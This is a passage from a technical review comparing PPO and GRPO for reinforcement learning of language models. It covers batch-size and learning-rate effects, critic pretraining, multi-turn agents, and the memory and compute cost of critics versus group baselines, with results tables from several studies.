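Comparisons across batch size also depend on whether the learning rate is adjusted. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO and doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. When they also multiplied the learning rate by √2, the model reached their target accuracy with the same number of responses as before. With the old learning rate, it needed 67% more. Their scaling rule worked for batches from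 512 to 8,192 responses but failed above that range.

Wei and colleagues used one policy learning rate, $10^{-6}$, for every language-model run. Under the square-root rule, the rate in their mathematics experiments would be 32 times higher at a batch of 4,096 than at 4. This extrapolates far beyond the range in which the rule was tested, but one rate is unlikely to suit both batch sizes. PPO and GRPO had the same learning rate and number of rollouts at each batch size, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The batch size at which they tie might change if each method had its own tuned rate. For example, a rate that is too high for small batches would probably hurt the noisier method more.

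Li and colleagues also tested PPO, but on a different model, so their results can't show which algorithm is better. They found that the policy's gradient norm fell as the batch grew, while the critic's was noisier and stayed nearly flat, so the best batch size for the policy may not be the best for the critic.

### Advantages given to the critic

PPO started with pretrained critics. In mathematics, Wei and colleagues pretrained the critic on 3,200 responses from the base model, as many as a whole training run uses at a batch of 4, so PPO had twice as much data in that comparison. The terminal critic was pretrained on 16,000 episodes, compared with 25,600 in the run at a batch of 128. This extra data matters less at larger batches.

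The critics also received information hidden from the policy: the correct answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and the target state of the computer in the terminal tasks. A check on the mathematics task suggests that this information did not affect the result much. By the end of a response, a critic with the information explained 97% of the variance in rewards and one without it explained 53%, but the policies trained with them differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems. The team did not run this check on the terminal tasks, where PPO's lead was largest.

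Terminal results also come from one training run for each method and batch size. The reported errors come from repeated tests of the finished model, so they don't include variation between training runs. PPO led in all four comparisons at the two smaller batch sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the two comparisons at each batch size shared a single GRPO run.

All the language models had 3 or 4 billion parameters and were trained on rewards that a program could check. With a learned preference reward, the responses in a small group would rarely all get the same reward, and there would be no correct answer to give the critic, so PPO's lead at small batch sizes could be smaller.

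### DeepSeek's comparison and the choice of λ

An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO with GRPO on MATH problems. The model was DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token. PPO came close to GRPO when λ was tuned to 1. This agrees with Wei's mathematics results, in which PPO tied GRPO at large batches only when it bootstrapped lightly. The DeepSeek comparison varied λ but not the batch size, so it can't show whether PPO would have beaten GRPO with fewer responses.

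DeepSeek's developers also argue that putting the KL penalty in the reward, as PPO does, may discourage long responses because the penalty accumulates over tokens. If the log-ratio averages 0.01 per token and β is 0.05, a 2,000-token response loses 1 point, as much as it could receive for a correct answer. This follows from the objective itself, since the divergence between two distributions over whole responses is a sum over tokens. Because of this effect, a difference between the two methods on long reasoning need not come from the critic.

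### Classical control with rewards at every step

De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, compared PPO with GRPO and several simpler baselines on five standard control tasks, with ten runs per setting. PPO did clearly better on every task except CartPole, a short pole-balancing task. On CartPole it often reached the maximum score and then deteriorated, probably because its settings allowed too much training on the same data. The methods without a critic performed similarly, whether they subtracted a batch mean, a moving average or even a random number.

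The experiment did not match PPO with the other methods on discounting or update frequency. PPO used a discount factor of 0.99 and updated after every 128 steps in each of eight parallel environments. The other methods used no discounting in the main comparison and waited for complete episodes. An episode of HalfCheetah lasts 1,000 steps, so in one million steps PPO had about 977 rounds of updates and the other methods had 125. HalfCheetah was also the task on which no critic-free method learned without discounting. GRPO made progress there with a discount factor of 0.9.

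GRPO's groups were also poor because they combined episodes from different starting states, so a high return could reflect an easy start instead of good actions. Groups of eight generally worked better than larger groups, and mostly still did after the researchers adjusted for the number of updates. Wei's control experiments avoided mixing starting states within a group by repeating each one.

PPO needed bootstrapping to learn the standard HalfCheetah task, but Wei and colleagues found almost no difference between light bootstrapping and none in their version. One likely reason is that an action in the standard task soon affects the runner's speed and therefore its reward, so a critic can learn from nearby evidence. Wei's version gives one reward at the end. De Oliveira and colleagues point out that RLHF has final rewards too, along with clear endings and a strong pretrained policy, all of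 which make it easier to do without a critic.

### Multi-turn agents and turn-level critics

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, trained agents on WebShop and Sokoban, two of the tasks in the EVPO experiments. They compared GRPO with ordinary token-level PPO and with their own version of PPO, which treats each complete turn as one action. In their version, the critic predicts a value after each message from the environment, and every token in the agent's reply gets the same advantage. The table gives average rewards, which are on different scales for the two tasks.

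| Task and model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

In the two settings where GRPO was stable, its results were within 0.01 of token-level PPO's. The critic therefore helped mainly by preventing crashes. On WebShop with long reasoning, neither removing the division by the standard deviation nor removing the KL penalty prevented the crash. Using more questions with fewer attempts at each only delayed it. The researchers attribute the crashes to noisy advantages and to giving every turn the same credit.

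*Turn-PPO* goes too far in concluding that GRPO is fundamentally limited in multi-turn tasks. Wei's GRPO agents improved at every batch size in episodes of up to 64 turns. Wei's training runs made one update per batch and discarded tokens with extreme probability ratios, while the main *Turn-PPO* runs made four updates per batch with ordinary clipping. The update rule could therefore be part of the problem, as it was in several of the critic-repair experiments.

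Treating turns as actions also means that λ applies once per turn instead of once per token. Token-level PPO worked only with both λ and the discount factor γ at 1, because even slightly lower values almost eliminated the final reward's signal at early tokens. The turn-level version worked best at λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. With ten turns, the first still receives about 35% of that signal. If λγ were 0.999 per token, less than 1% would remain after 5,000 tokens. Li and colleagues could therefore use bootstrapping and still keep a substantial signal for the agent's early decisions.

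### Agreement on long tasks

In these experiments, PPO compares better with GRPO when an episode contains many decisions. The earlier EVPO experiments also favoured PPO on WebShop and Sokoban, and Bai and colleagues found that a critic without pretraining scored below GRPO on single-turn mathematics but 1.4 points above it with tool use. Only Wei's control experiments varied episode length on the same task. In the others, longer tasks also had different rewards, models and environments, so length may not fully explain the difference.

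In these comparisons, bootstrapping from token to token was also risky when the reward came only at the end. PPO did better on mathematics with λ at or near 1 in both DeepSeek's and Wei's comparisons, and *Turn-PPO* needed the same setting until it changed the unit of action. The control tasks with frequent rewards were the exception.

Short preference tasks have few of the conditions that favoured a critic. Ziegler and colleagues' runs on style tasks, for example, used batches of 1,024 responses of 24 tokens each. In Wei's mathematics runs, GRPO had caught up with PPO by that batch size, even though the responses could be 170 times as long.

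## Memory and compute: the price of a critic and of doing without one

A critic can reduce the number of rollouts a training run needs, most clearly on long tasks with small batches. Whether this saves memory and compute overall depends on how much of each it takes to store and train the critic, and how much a group baseline would need instead. We can estimate both with simple arithmetic, then check the estimates against measurements.

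### Memory for four models

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. With 16-bit weights and the Adam optimiser, a common assumption is 16 bytes per trained parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit copy of the weight, and 8 for Adam's two running averages. A frozen parameter needs only the 2-byte weight.

If PPO's four models have 7 billion parameters each, the policy and the critic take 112 GB each, and the reward and reference models take 14 GB each, for a total of 252 GB. Removing the critic cuts this by 44%, to 140 GB. The 112 GB reduction matches what Kazemnejad and colleagues reported for VinePPO, which dropped the 7B critic.

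The saving varies with the set-up.

| Set-up | With a critic | Without | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four 7B models | 252 GB | 140 GB | 44% |
| A program checks answers, so there is no reward model | 238 GB | 126 GB | 47% |
| No reward model, and no reference model because β = 0 | 224 GB | 112 GB | 50% |
| Four 7B models, with optimiser state offloaded to ordinary memory | 84 GB | 56 GB | 33% |
| InstructGPT's sizes: 175B policy and reference model, 6B critic and reward model | 3,258 GB | 3,162 GB | 3% |

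These figures exclude the memory used for generating text and for storing activations, which are the intermediate results a model keeps for the backward pass. Activation memory grows with the length and number of responses, and a critic adds activations of its own.

Sharding splits the stored values across GPUs, so each GPU holds less, though the total stays the same. Spread evenly over four 80 GB GPUs, the 252 GB would leave 17 GB on each for everything else, while the 140 GB would leave 45 GB. The GPUs must exchange the pieces during training, which takes time. Offloading frees GPU memory by moving the precise weights and Adam's averages to the host computer, but moving data back and forth slows each update.

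Li and colleagues, who developed ReMax, measured the memory difference with a 7B Llama 2 model. ReMax used about 46% less GPU memory than PPO, close to the calculated 44%. The frozen reward model accounted for only 4% of PPO's memory. On 80 GB GPUs, PPO needed offloading and ReMax did not.

ReMax also ran about 1.6 times as fast as PPO, even though it generates an extra greedy response for every prompt, because it has no critic to train and the memory it saves leaves room for larger batches. The speed-up would therefore probably be smaller on GPUs with enough memory to run PPO without offloading.

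### The critic's work in each iteration

A forward pass through a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass takes about four. The table applies this rule to models of equal size that make one pass over the batch.

| Step | Operations per parameter and token |
|---|---|
| The policy generates the response | 2 |
| The reward model scores it | 2 |
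| The reference model computes its log-probabilities | 2 |
| Forward and backward pass to update the policy | 6 |
| The critic predicts a value at every token | 2 |
| Forward and backward pass to update the critic | 6 |

The critic raises the total by two-thirds, from 12 to 20. With four passes over each batch, as in Ziegler and colleagues' runs, it would raise the total by 87%, from 30 to 56. The optimiser steps add little arithmetic, but they read and write all of the critic's optimiser state.

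Running time rises less than the operation count does, because generation is slow relative to its arithmetic. The policy produces tokens one at a time and reads its weights from memory for each, while the other steps process a whole response at once. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, describe sequential generation as the main component of running time. They also say the critic doubles the computation in the training stage, which agrees with the two equal updates in the table.

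A critic also needs compute outside the training iteration, for example to pretrain it and tune its settings. If a team has to repeat a full-size run to find good settings, the repeat uses more compute than the critic adds to any single run.

### What group baselines cost

Group baselines replace the critic with more responses per prompt. If the total number of responses is fixed, larger groups don't increase the compute needed for generation, but the batch covers fewer prompts. Grouping does save a little compute, because the system can process the shared prompt once and reuse the result for every response in the group.

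A group produces no gradient when all its rewards are the same. On a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, this happens to 43% of groups of eight and 19% of groups of sixteen. At a success rate of 1%, it happens to 92% of groups of eight. DAPO discards such groups and samples others, so at a 10% success rate it would need to generate about 1.75 groups of eight for each one it keeps.

But a critic could not avoid all of this apparent waste. If it correctly predicted a 10% chance of success, each failure would have an advantage of only −0.1, so eight failures would still provide little information. It is fairer to compare how many responses each method needs for a given precision. By the earlier variance calculation, a leave-one-out baseline needs $G/(G-1)$ times as many responses as a baseline that perfectly predicts each prompt's success rate, which is 14% more for groups of eight.

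Asynchronous training also has to wait for the slowest episode in each group, which is one reason SAO's developers chose to train on single episodes. If one episode in twenty is exceptionally slow, 34% of groups of eight and 56% of groups of sixteen contain at least one slow episode.

One way to avoid this wait without a critic is to store a success estimate for each prompt. *SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps weighted counts of past successes and failures, and uses the share of successes as the baseline for a single new response. Each time the policy that generates text is updated, older results lose 12.5% of their weight, so after five updates they count about half as much as new ones. The method needs initial estimates made before training and prompts that recur during it.

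Ruan and colleagues compared SPO++ only with an earlier version of the same idea, so their results don't show how it compares with a critic. A similar baseline did poorly in Hou and colleagues' experiments.

### How much time generation takes

Rollouts take up most of the running time when agents work through long tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to repair software on SWE-bench. Rollouts took 81.8% of execution time, including time spent running the agent's commands, even with four times as many GPUs assigned to rollouts as to training.

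Increasing the number of GPUs assigned to rollouts from 16 to 24 reduced rollout time by only 10.3%, because each GPU handled fewer episodes but still had to read the model's weights for every token. The steps of an episode also have to happen in order, so Zhu and colleagues estimate that rollouts would take 216 seconds per batch even with unlimited GPUs, compared with 164 seconds for training.

This imbalance can hide the extra training time a critic needs. In their system, rollouts and training run at the same time on separate GPUs, and rollouts took at least 4.5 times as long. A critic that doubled the training time would have fitted within the training GPUs' idle time. It would still have used GPU time that could go to generating rollouts, as *PEARL* proposes.

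### When a critic pays for itself

Suppose that generation takes 80% of the time of a critic-free run and policy training takes 20%, and that training a critic costs as much as training the policy. For every 100 GPU-hours of the critic-free run, PPO would need 120 to process the same number of rollouts. If it needs only a fraction $q$ of those rollouts, it costs less when

$$120\,q<100,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<0.833.$$

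The critic therefore has to reduce the number of rollouts by more than about 17%. In general, if policy training takes a share $f$ of the critic-free run and the critic costs $c$ times as much to train as the policy, the required reduction is

$$\frac{cf}{1+cf}.$$

This is simply the critic's share of the PPO run's cost.

| Policy training's share of the critic-free run | Small critic, $c=0.25$ | Equal cost, $c=1$ | Twice the cost, $c=2$ |
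|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 5% | 17% | 29% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 50% |

The proportions in *PEARL* give a threshold of about 15% if we add up the time of the two stages, but about 5% if we add up GPU time, because four times as many GPUs worked on rollouts. ReMax's speed advantage implies a threshold of 37.5%, the reduction in iterations that PPO would need to take the same time. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the length of the task and on whether the critic fits in memory.

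Pretraining the critic adds a fixed amount of compute, which matters less in larger training runs. If it takes 5% as much compute as the critic-free run, the threshold in the 80/20 example rises from 17% to 21%.

A critic that predicts only how hard each prompt is will often miss the 17% target. Ignoring the benefit of covering more prompts, even perfect predictions would save just one response in $G$ compared with a leave-one-out baseline, which is 25% for groups of four, 12.5% for groups of eight and 6% for groups of sixteen. To meet the target against groups of six or more, a critic has to tell good partial responses from bad ones, or save time by removing the wait for a group.

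By Wei and colleagues' GPU-hour estimates, the critic easily met the target for terminal agents at small batch sizes, but not at the largest.

### Small critics

The simplest way to reduce a critic's memory and compute is to make it smaller. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained a 14B policy for mathematics with much smaller critics. A single 4B critic worked. A single 1.7B critic was enough for an 8B policy but not for the 14B one.

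Liu and colleagues made the 1.7B size usable by averaging two critics and dividing the responses to each prompt between them for training. Two copies of the same pretrained model trained on the same data made almost identical predictions, so averaging them helped little. Assuming 16 bytes per parameter, two 1.7B critics need 54 GB, compared with 224 GB for one 14B critic. Liu and colleagues report that peak memory was about 20% lower than with ordinary PPO and that each training step took about 20 seconds less.

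The 14B policy scored about 3 points higher with two 4B critics than with GRPO, averaged over four benchmarks. The gain may not come entirely from the critics, because the method also ignores the advantages at the 20% of positions where the critics agree most and excludes the 20% where they disagree most from the entropy bonus. In separate tests, these two changes accounted for about 6 and 7 points, respectively.

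Small critics are somewhat less accurate, and larger ones still produced better policies in the same experiments. The method uses less memory than PPO but doesn't reduce generation, because it still samples a group of responses per prompt to divide between the critics. Groups of 32 worked well. The experiments used only Qwen3 models and responses of at most 8,192 tokens.

### A critic inside the policy

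In *SAPO*, Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the separate critic network by having the policy predict its own values. They reserved two entries in the model's vocabulary that it never generates. The predicted value is the difference between the model's raw scores for these entries just before the agent starts a turn. The same forward pass produces the probabilities for the policy update.

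A second prediction, made at the end of the turn, estimates the value of what the agent has just written. It isn't used to compute the advantage, but training it improves the shared representation that the first prediction depends on. Without this training, success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, fell by 2.4 points for the 1.5B model and 4.9 for the 7B model.

The table shows success rates averaged over three runs.

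| Task and model | GRPO | PPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6% | 95.8% | 96.1% |
| ALFWorld, 14B | 83.8% | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1% | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| WebShop, 14B | 77.2% | 84.8% | 84.4% |

SAPO matched PPO throughout, with 15.2% to 35.6% lower peak memory. On ALFWorld, each iteration took 22.6% less time with the 1.5B model and 23.6% less with the 7B model. Liang and colleagues found that the separate critic took up roughly a quarter of the time in a PPO iteration. By the break-even rule, such a critic would have to reduce rollouts by about 25%, more than in the 80/20 example.

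Memory use fell most for the 1.5B model on WebShop, from 139.1 GB to 89.6 GB. The 16-byte rule predicts a saving of only 24 GB from removing a critic of that size. Activations probably account for much of the rest, so the rule can badly underestimate the memory needed for a small critic that processes long episodes.

When the policy and critic share a network, learning values can interfere with learning the policy. Success earned a reward of 10 in these experiments, and predicting such large numbers would have required large changes to the model's raw scores, so the team divided the value targets by 10. Without this step, ALFWorld success fell to 80.5% for the 1.5B model and 85.7% for the 7B model. Stiennon's team had found a separate critic clearly better than a shared one on summaries, so the good results on these two agent tasks may not carry over to preference rewards.

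SAPO also gives every token in a turn the same advantage. This suits an agent that takes many turns. In ordinary preference training, the model writes one response, so there would be only one usable prediction, made from the prompt alone. That prediction would be a learned estimate of the prompt's difficulty, and SAPO could not reward some parts of the response more than others.

### A frozen model for any policy

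An ordinary critic needs continual training because the policy keeps changing. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a fixed value model that takes as input 256 earlier prompts, each with a record of whether the current policy succeeded. From these, it predicts the policy's chance of success on a new prompt. As the policy improves, only the examples have to change.

Accuracy here is AUC, the probability that a value model rates a prompt the policy usually solves above one it usually fails. Random guessing gives 0.5. On prompts absent from the value models' training, V0 scored 0.69 to 0.71 across three policies, while an ordinary critic scored 0.51 to 0.56. When prompts could recur, the ordinary critic scored 0.83 to 0.90 over the whole run, close to V0's 0.88 to 0.91. This suggests that the ordinary critic mostly memorised individual prompts, which matters less if a training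 run repeats its prompts many times.

Zhang and colleagues used V0 to decide how many responses GRPO should generate for each prompt. Their formula estimates the useful signal from $B$ responses to a prompt with success rate $p$ as

$$B(1-p)\big[1-(1-p)^{B-1}\big].$$

For eight responses, this value is 0.8 at a success rate of 90%, 4.0 at 50%, 3.8 at 10% and 0.5 at 1%. The system therefore allocates less compute to prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. On a set of olympiad problems, accuracy was about 2% higher than with the same kind of allocation without V0.

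V0 predicts only from the prompt, so it can't be used to locate errors in a response or to bootstrap within one. GRPO still needs groups if V0 is used only to distribute responses among prompts. *V0.5* (2026) combines V0's prediction with the rewards of a few responses to form the baseline. Its gradients were smaller and steadier than GRPO's, but a smaller gradient can mean less signal as well as less noise.

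Preparing V0 also takes a lot of compute. For each of the three policies, the team saved about 247 versions during training and generated more than 10,000 responses from each version, or about 2.5 million responses per policy. V0 stayed reasonably accurate when they applied it to a model family outside its training data, so a laboratory could spread this compute over many training runs. For a single run, training an ordinary critic or sampling groups would probably take less compute.
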